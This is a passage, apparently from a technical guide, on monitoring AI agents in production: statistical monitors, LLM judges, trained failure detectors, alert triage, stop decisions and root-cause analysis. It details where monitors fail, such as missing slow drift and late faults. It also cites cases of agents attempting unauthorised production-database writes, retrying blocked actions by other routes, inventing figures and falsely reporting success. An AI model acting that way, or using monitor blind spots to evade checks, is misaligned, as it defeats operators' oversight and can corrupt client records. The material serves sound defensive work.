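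The contract check raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context and 44% of the loops, nearly always within one step, but none of the other injected faults. In a set of 30 runs that Dubey left to fail naturally, the completion check caught all seven that were silently abandoned. When Dubey provoked agents into inventing figures, the grounding check caught about six of 11 invented inputs.

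All five checks assume the tool's data is correct. If the ledger contains $13,200 where it should contain $31,200, an agent that copies the wrong figure exactly will pass, and catching the error requires a second source.

### A monitor trained on healthy runs

A statistical monitor learns the pattern of healthy runs and raises an alarm when a new run departs too far from it, so it doesn't need a list of faults. It takes telemetry from each step and outputs a score.

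Dubey's basic version turns each step into a list of 43 numbers in three channels. Thirty-two summarise the text by counting short sequences of characters, four measure how uncertain the model was about its words, and seven describe the action, including its type, duration, output length and any error. Later versions add measures of behaviour, such as how closely the text still resembles the task, and of content, such as whether a search result matches the query.

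The monitor turns these numbers into an alarm in four stages:

1. A small network predicts the numbers for the next step from the steps so far. Most of the network is random and fixed, and only its last layer is fitted to healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds.
2. When the step arrives, the monitor measures how far the prediction was off, relative to the errors that are normal in healthy runs.
3. It adds the excess error to a running total for each channel, with a floor at zero, as in the CUSUM test for many runs.
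4. It compares the largest of the three totals with a threshold.

Suppose the monitor subtracts an allowance of 0.5 from each standardised error and alerts when a running total passes 4.5. One odd step with an error of 3 adds 2.5, and five ordinary steps bring the total back to zero. A loop that produces an error of 1.5 at every step adds 1 each time and triggers the alarm at the fifth step.

Keeping a separate total for each channel prevents a fault in one from being hidden by the others. If the four uncertainty measures each moved by 3 and the other 39 didn't move, the average change across all 43 would be only 0.28. Dubey found that separating the channels contributed more to the monitor's advantage than the type of network did.

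To set the threshold, Dubey ran the monitor on healthy runs that it hadn't been fitted to and recorded the highest score in each. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the level that only 5% of those scores exceed. The highest score is the right one to use because a monitor can raise a false alarm at any step of a run.

Preparing the telemetry and scoring a step take less than a millisecond in total. The monitor works nearly as well without the uncertainty measures, which many commercial providers don't supply.

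### Faults that the monitor misses

The monitor's detection rate depended heavily on the fault and the set of runs. Across nine sets, it caught 48% to 100% of loops and 17% to 100% of tool-error cascades. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five sets that contained them. It missed slow drift because each step differed only slightly from the one before.

Corrupted content was harder to detect. The monitor caught at most 20% of the runs in which a search returned the wrong document, and at most half of those with a malformed result. Adding the content measures raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% across 313 runs. These measures can't help when the corruption doesn't appear in the text the monitor receives.

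The monitor was also much better at detecting unusual actions than false statements on ATBench, an outside collection of safe and unsafe runs. It caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

A fault near the end of a run also leaves the monitor too little time. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler detector that measures how unusual the latest step is and keeps no running total. The monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps remained after the fault, but only nine points higher when three or fewer remained.

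This weakness hurt the monitor badly on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs by other researchers. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the decisive error, and the monitor caught none of those. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught only 4.8% of all failures. Yet its AUROC was 0.745. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random scoring would give 0.5. A monitor can rank runs fairly well and still be nearly useless as an alarm, so buyers need to know the share of failures it catches at a stated false-alarm rate.

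The monitor did worst on failures that had not been injected. Of the 30 runs in which Dubey injected no faults, 11 failed. Seven ended silently, three contained invented counts, and one included material from outside its sources. The monitor caught only one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC for the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to score healthy runs as more suspicious than failed ones. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they are a good reason to distrust detection rates based on injected faults.

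### Recalibrating after a model change

This kind of monitor learns one agent's normal behavior, which changes when the agent's model changes. Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent that used Qwen and then applied it to one that used Llama, with the same tasks, tools and planned faults. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The poor result therefore came from the old calibration, not from any special difficulty in monitoring the Llama runs.

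Temperature, tools and normal response times all affect the monitor's baseline for a healthy run, so a change in any of them is a reason to recalibrate, as is a change of model. Recalibration doesn't always prevent false alarms. In one experiment at temperature 0.9, a monitor fitted to healthy runs at that temperature still raised alarms on 36% of them.

Refitting the monitor takes seconds, but collecting healthy runs takes longer. With 20 healthy runs, an operator aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate would set the threshold at the highest score and have a 12% chance that the true rate was above 10%. With 100 healthy runs and the threshold at the fifth-highest score, that chance falls to about 2%. A firm with 1,000 runs a day could collect 100 healthy ones in a few hours, while a firm with 100 runs a week would need at least a week.

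Someone also has to establish that the runs are healthy. If the new model has a fault from the start and nobody notices, the monitor will learn the fault as normal behaviour. Deterministic checks help because they need no calibration. They can protect the agent while the operator collects runs, and can filter out some bad runs.

The operator may not know that the model has changed, as when the provider changed a default setting in the earlier example. A sudden rise in alarms across all kinds of task suggests such a change. Before investigating each run separately, the administrator should check whether the answering model, its settings or the response times have changed.

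### Judges that read each step

A judge receives the task and the steps so far, and decides whether the agent has gone wrong. It can explain its verdict and recognise faults that no rule covers, but every check requires a model call.

Dubey tested a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts from labelled runs. It detected 54.8% of the faults and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the healthy cases, the same rates as in the earlier correction for an imperfect judge. The error ranges are wide, at 44% to 65% for detection and 2% to 13% for false flags.

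The judge and the statistical monitor missed different faults. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of those with corrupted context, while the monitor caught every corrupted-context case in the same set. Goal drift is easy to spot by reading, because a pension plan plainly doesn't answer a question about a rental property, but a corrupted search result may read well. The monitor is unlikely to catch every case of corruption elsewhere, because it often missed wrong documents and malformed results in other sets.

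Asking a judge about every step gives it many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 5% of healthy steps and its mistakes are independent, it will raise a false alarm in 40% of healthy ten-step runs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, found even higher rates when they asked general-purpose models to check each step of healthy runs:

| Judge | Healthy runs with a false alarm | Seconds per check | Price per 1,000 checks |
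|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43% | 25.8 | $2.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 10.6 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 12.1 | $0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 1.3 | $1.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 3.6 | $3.69 |

An operator with 10,000 ten-step runs a week could check every step for a modest $24 to $369 a week. Time is a bigger obstacle. If the agent had to wait for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check each step, a ten-step run would take more than four minutes longer. The operator could let the agent continue during the check, but the agent might then do something irreversible before the check finishes.

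### AgentForesight, PrefixGuard and Trajectory Guard

Training a detector on labelled runs can reduce these errors. Three systems from 2026 differ mainly in the labels they need, which largely determine how hard each system is for an operator to adopt.

AgentForesight needs the most detailed labels. Zhang and colleagues trained this 7-billion-parameter judge on runs labelled with the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction could have turned failure into success. The researchers planted some of these errors. For natural failures, they used several language model calls to propose a step and others to vote on it, so those labels depend partly on a model's judgment. Their dataset is AFTraj-2K, on which Dubey's monitor performed poorly.

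On the test runs, AgentForesight raised an alarm in 125 of 163 failed runs and four of 169 healthy ones. It identified the exact step of the error in 97 of the failed runs. It scored 66.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines these exact identifications with the wrong and missed alarms, while the best general-purpose judge scored 46.6.

That score does not depend on how soon an alarm comes. Only 50 of the 125 alarms came at the decisive step, 44 came one step later, and 28 came later still. If we count only alarms that came at once and named the right step, AgentForesight caught 28.8% of the failures, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 41.1% but raised far more false alarms. This comparison matters more than the overall score for an operator who needs to prevent an irreversible payment.

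For PrefixGuard, Huang and colleagues train a small network to estimate, after each step, the risk that the run will fail. Training requires only a label for each past run showing whether it succeeded. A language model helps convert the logs into a common format once, before training, and the finished monitor makes no language model calls. Most operators could obtain outcome labels more easily than step labels, but they would need many, since the training sets ranged from about 4,200 to 24,000 runs.

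PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark, with a target of 10% false alarms. Actual false-alarm rates ranged from about 7% to 13%. The operator can choose how far ahead PrefixGuard looks. On a customer-service benchmark, a version that predicted failure within three steps caught nearly every failed run, with 17% of the run remaining on average. A version that predicted failure at any later point caught 88%, with 55% of the run remaining. The earlier warning is more useful when each step is expensive or harmful.

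Every task in the PrefixGuard test also appeared in its training data through different runs, so part of what the network learned may be which tasks tend to fail. Huang and colleagues say its performance on unfamiliar tasks and agents is unmeasured, and an operator should test this before relying on the network.

The third system needs no real failures for training. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a network on 5,752 normal sequences of actions. The network learns whether the actions suit the task and whether their order makes sense. Advani chose the alarm threshold using faulty sequences that GPT-5 had made by inserting wrong steps into good ones.

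Trajectory Guard caught 91% of similar artificial faults in new sequences, and its reported precision implies false alarms on about 5% of normal sequences. On two outside collections, it caught 86% and 92% of faulty sequences, but those collections contained no normal sequences, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. It checks each sequence in 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 557 to 735 milliseconds for the judges that Advani called through an API.

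| System | Labels for training | Cost of one check | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's monitor | Healthy runs | Under 1 millisecond per step | 54% | 17% |
| Trajectory Guard | Normal runs, plus artificial faults for the threshold | 32 milliseconds per sequence | 91% of artificial faults | About 5% |
| PrefixGuard | Success or failure of each run | A small network, with no language-model call | 56–93% | 7–13% |
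| AgentForesight | The step of the decisive error | 1.03 seconds per step on an H200 processor | 77% | 2.4% |

These figures come from different runs, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The only rough comparison is on AFTraj-2K, where AgentForesight caught 77% of failures and Dubey's monitor caught 4.8%. Step labels and a language model can evidently make a large difference when failures come late in short runs.

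The log-analysis survey by Wang and colleagues separates detectors that use signals, such as timing and repetition, from those that interpret a run in light of its task. By this distinction, Dubey's monitor and PrefixGuard are signal detectors, and AgentForesight is an interpreter. Trajectory Guard falls between the two because it uses numerical signals to compare the actions with the task.

The survey also distinguishes online detectors, which give their result during the run, from offline ones. Only four of the nine anomaly detection studies it covers used online detectors. Dubey's monitor, PrefixGuard and AgentForesight all work online. Advani tested Trajectory Guard on complete sequences, so the results apply best to an agent that writes out a full plan before acting. For an agent that decides each step as it goes, the operator would have to test Trajectory Guard again on partial runs.

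### Combining the detectors

An operator can start with the detectors that take little compute and are rarely wrong. Permission rules should run before each action, and limits on steps, spending and repetition should apply throughout the run. The contract check can run on each tool result as it arrives, and the totals, grounding and completion checks can run on the answer before it reaches the user.

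The statistical monitor and the judge can then look for faults that no rule or check covers. How the operator combines them matters a great deal. As an illustration, take the monitor's 54% detection and 17% false alarms, and the judge's 54.8% and 5.2%, and assume that their mistakes are independent:

| Alert when | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either one raises an alarm | 79% | 21% |
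| Both raise an alarm | 30% | 0.9% |

If the two miss different faults, as in Dubey's test, the first arrangement catches more than 79% and the second catches less than 30%. An operator who calls the judge only after the monitor raises an alarm is using the second arrangement. The judge then never checks the slow drift that the monitor missed, however good it is at recognising goal drift.

Dubey simulated a monitor that decided when to call the judge. With an assumed judge that detected 90% of faults, this setup kept 82% of the detections the judge would have made by checking every step, using 8% of the calls. With the measured judge, it kept only 43%. Calling a judge selectively saves money, but an operator has to measure its own judge before deciding whether the savings are worth the missed faults.

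It is better to call the judge both when the monitor raises an alarm and at fixed points, such as every tenth step and before any action that is hard to reverse. The judge may then catch drift in runs the monitor doesn't flag. Because false alarms can outnumber real ones when failures are rare, an alarm from either the monitor or the judge should usually pause the run or prompt a further check. A broken permission rule can justify ending the run.

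### Correct runs that look abnormal

A monitor trained on healthy runs measures how unfamiliar a run is, not how wrong it is. Suppose an accountant asks the tax agent about a farm that a family trust owns in two countries. The agent uses a treaty database it has never needed before, takes 25 steps instead of the usual six, and answers correctly. The new tool, the extra steps and the unusual vocabulary all raise the monitor's anomaly score.

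A run's length alone can cause detection errors. Trajectory Guard compresses each sequence into a fixed number of values, and Advani found that it became less accurate on sequences of more than ten steps because it reconstructed long valid ones poorly. An operator that gives its agent harder work may therefore see more false alarms even if the agent handles the work well.

Judges can also treat an error as decisive when the agent goes on to recover from it. This happened in three of AgentForesight's four false alarms. In one, an agent was checking the answer to an algebra problem when its tool reported that 13 did not equal 11. AgentForesight flagged the tool's message as a decisive error, but the agent worked through the problem again, confirmed that the answer was 11, and finished correctly.

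Such alarms may be more common in practice than the 2.4% rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues excluded successful runs that contained a tool error or strayed from a subgoal. This gave them clean training examples, but it also made the healthy test runs unusually tidy. Agents in real use often fail with one approach and then find another that works.

When an alarm is due to unfamiliarity, the administrator can check the result before deciding what to do with the run. If the farm answer cites the right treaty and its figures match the tool results, the run can continue, and the operator can add it to the healthy examples for the next calibration. Someone who knows the subject should approve each addition, because if the operator automatically adds every run that nobody complained about, plausible mistakes will enter the baseline and the monitor will gradually stop flagging them.

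## Sorting alerts and deciding who is called

Triage means sorting alerts by severity and deciding who or what handles each one. Operators need it because most alerts are false when failures are rare, even if the monitor is fairly good.

### Precision when failures are rare

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs a day and 2% of them fail. Its monitor catches 54% of failures and flags 17% of healthy runs, the rates Dubey measured for a statistical monitor. It raises 108 true alerts (54% of 200) and 1,666 false ones (17% of 9,800). Only about 6% of the alerts are real, a share called the monitor's precision.

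If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one day's alerts would take 37 people eight hours. The monitor still narrows the search, because one in 16 flagged runs has failed, compared with one in 50 of all runs.

If F is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = d × F ÷ [d × F + f × (1 − F)]

When F is small, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching more failures.

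| Change to the monitor | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 1,666 | 6% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 200 | 1,666 | 11% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 108 | 98 | 52% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% and detection halves | 54 | 98 | 36% |
| A judge must confirm each alert | 59 | 87 | 40% |

Raising the monitor's threshold to reach a 1% false-alarm rate would lower its detection rate, but even if detection halved, precision would be almost six times as high as before.

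A very low false-alarm rate is hard to prove. Dubey's deterministic checks raised no false alarms, but the test included so few healthy runs that their true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%, which would mean 490 false alerts a day here. An operator needs about 300 healthy runs without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculated the precision of a detector that flags 10% of healthy runs. A quarter of its alerts would be real if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review. A team that can check 150 runs a day would then review the 150 most suspicious, regardless of how many crossed the threshold.

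### Second checks and grouped alerts

The judge in the table is the one Dubey tested, and the figures are again calculated as if its mistakes were independent of the monitor's. The judge cuts the day's alerts from 1,774 to about 146, which three people could check, but it also closes 49 of the 108 real ones.

Other second checks have shown the same trade-off. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model on computer-security alerts. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 real ones. One attack can cause several alerts, so an attack disappears from the analysts' queue only if the model closes all of them. This happened to 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the monitor had detected.

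Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the actions of its coding agent. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower model then reconsiders each blocked action. Adding the slower model cut the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The test had only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true value of the 17% figure could be from about 9% to 30%.

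A simple classifier can be a better second check than a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which an agent reported success although the task had failed. For the same amount of human review, classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these runs as the best judge did. Whichever check an operator uses, people should read a random sample of the alerts it closes. In the example, about 3% of the closed alerts are real, so a daily sample of 100 would usually contain about three real ones.

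Grouping alerts that seem to share a cause also reduces the work. If the ledger service fails and 400 runs report the same error, an administrator needs only one ticket with a count of 400. Grouping doesn't change the number of false alerts, but it lets a person dismiss many of them with one decision.

Closing a group of alerts after checking only a few can hide real failures. Suppose a group of 1,200 alerts, all about unusually long runs, contains 24 real failures. An administrator who opens five of them has a 90% chance of seeing only healthy runs and may close the whole group. If the administrator opens 100, the chance falls to about 12%. Groups based on the same error from the same tool are safer than groups based on a vague symptom such as length.

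### The June 2026 triage experiment

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested a complete path from monitoring to triage. Their agent system carried out an audit procedure that looks for debts a company should have recorded before its year end. It worked on 120 bundles, one per company, of ten synthetic documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. It processed a clean version of every bundle and, for 100 of them, also a version with one planted error, for a total of 220 runs.

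The planted errors were wrong totals, wrong unit prices, mismatched quantities, mismatched supplier details and dates out of order. Each came in four levels of difficulty. The system also had two known defects in how its parts were connected. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

Eight monitors, none of which used a language model, covered three scopes:

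- Within-run monitors examined the documents in a single run.
- Cross-run monitors compared a run with all the other runs.
- A structural monitor checked whether every document the system expected had been processed.

Most of the monitors used z-scores, which give a value's distance from the average in standard deviations. If documents in a run are on average 90% complete after extraction, with a standard deviation of five points, a document at 78% has a z-score of −2.4. Most limits were 2.0. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values are further than that from the average in a given direction. Quality monitors flagged only low values, and efficiency monitors flagged only high ones. Some timing measures had a limit of 3.0 because a few healthy steps take a very long time.

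No value in a group of ten can exceed the z-score limit of 3.0, however extreme it is, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. The paper doesn't mention this problem, but it may be why the within-run monitor that used only this limit reported nothing in 220 runs. The cross-run monitors avoided it by excluding the run being examined from the average and standard deviation.

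Boston and colleagues adapted their four severity levels from a US military safety standard.

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process can no longer be trusted | Escalate at once and halt automated processing |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | People check a sample periodically |
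| L4, negligible | Almost no effect on operations | Handle automatically or defer |

The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage rules sent all 10,210 L3 findings to automatic tracking and all 243 L2 findings to people, which cut human work by a factor of 43. There were no L1 or L4 findings.

| Source of the findings | Number | Level | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that extracted data matches the document | 10,057 | L3 | Automatic tracking |
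| Other within-run monitors | 79 | L3 | Automatic tracking |
| Time spent in each stage, compared across runs | 74 | L3 | Automatic tracking |
| Completeness of extraction, compared across runs | 23 | L2 | People |
| Missing documents | 220 | L2 | People |

The reduction is less impressive than it looks. The 220 reports of missing documents came from hidden files that a Mac had added to the bundles, which raised the expected number of documents from ten to 20. Anyone assigned to the L2 findings would have met the same false alert in every run. The 10,057 findings sent to automatic tracking came from a real and serious defect, in which every document was read as an invoice. Boston and colleagues argue that such defects are the most important ones to fix, but under their rules this one wasn't sent to a person. Grouping findings by cause would have served the operator better. With one ticket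 for each of these two causes and the other 176 findings listed separately, people would have had 178 items, including the serious defect.

The monitors couldn't distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, although Boston and colleagues had expected the runs with errors to look more variable. Integration defects masked the planted errors. For example, when the system reads a bank statement as an invoice, the extraction fails the same way whether or not a figure in the statement is wrong. A defect that affects only some inputs, such as a tool that cuts off long documents, should mask errors only in those inputs. An operator whose monitors report thousands of identical findings should fix their common cause before judging the quality of the agent's work.

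The experiment leaves the routing rule largely untested. The method is supposed to weigh severity, probability and exposure (how widely a failure spreads), but the rule used only severity. Each monitor started with a suggested severity, and the final levels matched those suggestions exactly, so the rule only reproduced the researchers' settings. Nobody checked whether the 23 remaining L2 findings were worth a person's time, or how many important problems were among the L3 findings. The test also used one unfinished system and synthetic audit documents, so it can't show how triage would work on a mature agent in real use.

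### Choosing a response

Severity levels help only if people have agreed what to do at each level. Rao and colleagues report that one participant at the NIST workshops complained it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". An operator has five main options.

| Response | What speaks for it | Who needs the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The harm is small and easy to reverse | The administrator, who sets the rule in advance |
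| Notify | The harm grows slowly, and someone can still correct it tomorrow | The person notified, who must be able to investigate and choose a stronger response |
| Require approval | One action is hard to reverse, and the agent can wait | Someone who understands what the action will do |
| Pause | The run may be wrong, and the system can save its state and resume | The monitor or the person on call, with a named person who can resume the run |
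| Stop | Harm grows by the minute or is irreversible | The monitor, for events listed in advance, and the person on call, without further permission |

The choice between letting a run continue and stopping it depends partly on precision. If p is the chance that an alert is real, stopping is worthwhile when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of a false stop

At 6% precision, automatic stops are justified only if a correct stop averts more than 15 times the harm that a false stop causes. At 40%, the threshold is about 1.5 times. An operator who adds a good second check can therefore justify automatic stops for many more events.

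Making false stops less disruptive has the same effect. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. The system stops the agent and calls a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the process instead. With 0.4% of safe actions wrongly blocked, a session of 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block. Ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical, whereas a blocked action usually requires one retry.

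*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents are designed to try other routes after a refusal. One of those routes may be dangerous, so the limit on repeated blocks is essential.

A stop also needs someone with the authority to order it and a technical means of carrying it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentage is approximate. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents, and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms. Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance instruments. Only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep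 and when the system may restart, so operators have to settle these points themselves.

### A slow rise in cost

Suppose the tax-advice agent's average cost rises from $0.40 to $0.46 a run over three weeks. At 1,000 runs a day, the firm spends an extra $60 a day, or about four cents a minute, and nothing irreversible has happened. If the firm stopped the agent and each question then took an accountant ten minutes longer, its accountants would spend about 167 more hours a day answering questions.

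The alert should go to the administrator during working hours, since there is no reason to wake anyone at night. It should open one ticket with a deadline, perhaps five working days, and later alerts about the same rise should update that ticket. The administrator needs access to cost and quality records and the authority to ask the developer for help.

The ticket should also state what would make the problem more urgent. If the judge's flags also increase, the agent may be giving worse advice, and the case moves from L4 or L3 to L2. If daily spending doubles, the administrator should be able to restrict the agent to urgent work. A spending limit on each run should stay in force, since the average can rise slowly even when one looping run costs hundreds of dollars.

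### An unauthorised write to a live database

At two in the morning, the same agent tries to change records in the firm's live client ledger, although its task only requires reading them. Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case, in which its coding agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. The right response depends on whether the write succeeds.

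If a permission rule blocks the write, the ledger is unchanged. The system can record the attempt, tell the agent why it failed and let the run continue. A second attempt by any route should stop the run and notify the administrator, because the agent is now working around a restriction.

If the write succeeds, the monitor should stop the run before it calls anyone. An agent that changes 20 records a minute would alter 300 in the 15 minutes it might take a person to wake up and log in. Repeating a run that was stopped by mistake would take less work than repairing 300 client records, so the stop is justified even if most such alerts are false.

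Stopping the run may not be enough, because another run or a job the agent has scheduled may use the same password. The monitor therefore also needs the authority to revoke the agent's access to the database. The database should undo any half-finished change, because a stop in the middle of an update can leave a client's records inconsistent. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state".

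The person on call then preserves the trace and a copy of the altered ledger before repairing anything. The ledger's owner decides which records to restore and when the agent may have access again. This is an L1 event if the firm can no longer trust the ledger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates deleting rows from a production database 7 on a ten-point scale of harm.

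### Alert fatigue

People respond less carefully when they receive too many alerts, a problem hospitals have studied for years. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a nurse responds to between 150 and 400 alarms per patient per shift, and that only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to a clinical response. The monitor in the opening example has a precision of 6%, so administrators would also need to act on only a small share of its alerts.

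An alarm can be accurate and still require no action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid, while *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% are false or clinically insignificant. For example, a patient's heart rate may cross a limit and return to normal within seconds. Agents cause similar alerts when a tool fails once and the retry succeeds. Operators should therefore count both how many alerts were correct and how many led someone to act.

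Clear instructions help a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* studied intensive-care nurses before and after they received a manual. The share of alarms they investigated and acted on rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. They still silenced, ignored, switched off or responded late to more than half. A written plan would address the complaint from the NIST workshops, but it can't make up for too many alerts.

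The largest test of people supervising an agent is Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

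The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed. Requiring their approval as well would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 and interrupted every session many times. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, so an engineer responsible for a live database would probably be more careful. The results also come from Anthropic, which published them to support its decision to make the automatic check the default. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

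Real users also seem to approve requests out of habit. They accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Users surely reject some plans over preference, not danger, but the rejections show that people read plans. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

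Many requests also lack the information a person would need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users allowed actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the danger may lie outside the action. For example, sending an email may be harmless unless the agent has just copied client records into the attachment.

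A request for approval should therefore state what will change, whether anyone can reverse it, and which earlier steps led to it. Requests should also be rare. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Attackers may also cause approval fatigue deliberately, according to the same document, which is another reason to limit how many requests an agent can make.

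Operators can limit alerts to the number people have time to review. If two administrators each have three hours a day for alerts, and each alert takes ten minutes, the system should send them a total of at most 36 a day. The remaining alerts should stay in the log, with a record of what closed them. Naagarajan and Streif recommend this because someone could otherwise use a detector that needs little compute to find failed runs and quietly remove them.

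*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends dividing long periods of oversight into shifts, rotating people between tasks, and choosing reviewers who can evaluate the output and don't benefit from approving it. At the tax firm, the partner whose client is waiting for a return shouldn't be the only person who can restart a stopped agent.

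## Finding the cause after an alert

After an alert, the administrator knows that something is probably wrong but rarely knows why. Searching for the cause in a fixed order is faster because each stage leaves fewer explanations to check.

### The order of work

Suppose the tax-advice agent normally cites a superseded ruling in about 1% of its answers. On Thursday a monitor raises an alert because the share has reached 10%. The administrator works through seven stages:

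1. Confirm the fault. A tax expert reads some of the flagged answers. If the rulings are in fact current, the fault is in the judge.
2. Find the start time. Superseded rulings became more common on Tuesday afternoon, two days before the alert.
3. List what changed shortly before that. The developer edited the prompt on Monday, and the database company added a date filter to its search tool at noon on Tuesday. The firm also took on seasonal staff, but they arrived on Wednesday, too late to be the cause.
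4. Compare failing runs with healthy ones. Nearly all the failing runs used the date filter, and few of the healthy ones did.
5. Reproduce the failure. The same question, asked again with the filter on, brings back the old ruling.
6. Change one thing. The administrator turns off the filter and keeps the new prompt. Reversing both changes would also stop the failures, but nobody would know which change had caused them.
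7. Verify the fix, first on the questions that failed and then on live runs.

The date of the alert is a poor guide to when the problem started, since a slow decline can go on for weeks before a monitor detects it. With a CUSUM test, the usual estimate of the start is the last time the running total was at zero.

Release dates can also mislead, because old and new versions of an agent may run at the same time. Ge and colleagues report that the Claude Research team ran both during updates, since an agent might be halfway through its work when an update was released. In such a system, the version recorded with each run is better evidence than the release date.

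If harm is mounting, the operator should reverse every recent change at once and look for the cause afterward. To reproduce the failure, it will need a copy of the faulty configuration.

Verifying a fix takes more runs when the fault is rare. If nine of 14 runs with the date filter fail, five clean runs in a row would be convincing, because an unrepaired agent would manage that less than 1% of the time. If a fault affects one run in a hundred, it takes about 500 clean runs in a row to reach similar confidence.

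### Where the fault may lie

| Component | Example | What points to it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider lowers the default reasoning level | Every kind of task changes at the same moment | Run the same inputs with the old version or setting |
| Prompt | A new instruction to be brief makes the agent skip a search | Failures begin with one prompt version | Restore the old prompt and change nothing else |
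| Tools | A new date filter leaves out the latest rulings | Failing runs share a call or a form of result | Call the tool directly with the recorded arguments |
| Data | Nobody has refreshed the copy of the rulings | The tool works but returns old text | Look up the expected document by hand |
| Coordination | One agent passes on a client's income without the year | Each agent's output is reasonable, given its input | Compare the sender's message with what the receiver used |
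| Infrastructure | One server cuts off long responses | Failures cluster by server, region or time of day | Send the same request to another server |

Wang and colleagues divide agent faults into those within one agent (reasoning, action, memory and security) and those between agents (task specification, orchestration, communication and termination). Memory faults are easy to mistake for model faults. Many agents keep only the latest part of a long conversation, so an instruction from the first message may drop out of the model's input, and switching models won't restore it.

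Orchestration faults, such as a plan with a missing subtask, often can't be traced to a single agent. The administrator may examine every agent, find that each did its job, and wrongly conclude that the run failed by chance.

### Comparing runs with spectrum analysis

Spectrum analysis puts a number on the comparison between failing and healthy runs. Programmers originally used it to find faulty lines of code from the lines that failing tests had executed. For an agent, the unit can be an action, such as a particular tool call. One common way to score an action is the Ochiai formula:

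score = f ÷ √(F × (f + h))

F is the number of failing runs, f is the number of those that contain the action, and h is the number of healthy runs that contain it. The score is 1 if the action occurs in every failing run and no healthy one, and 0 if it never occurs in a failing run.

Suppose the administrator samples 100 runs, of which ten failed and 90 were healthy.

| Action | Failing runs | Healthy runs | Score |
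|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the date filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 9 ÷ √(10 × 14) = 0.76 |
| Opening model call | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10 ÷ √(10 × 100) = 0.32 |
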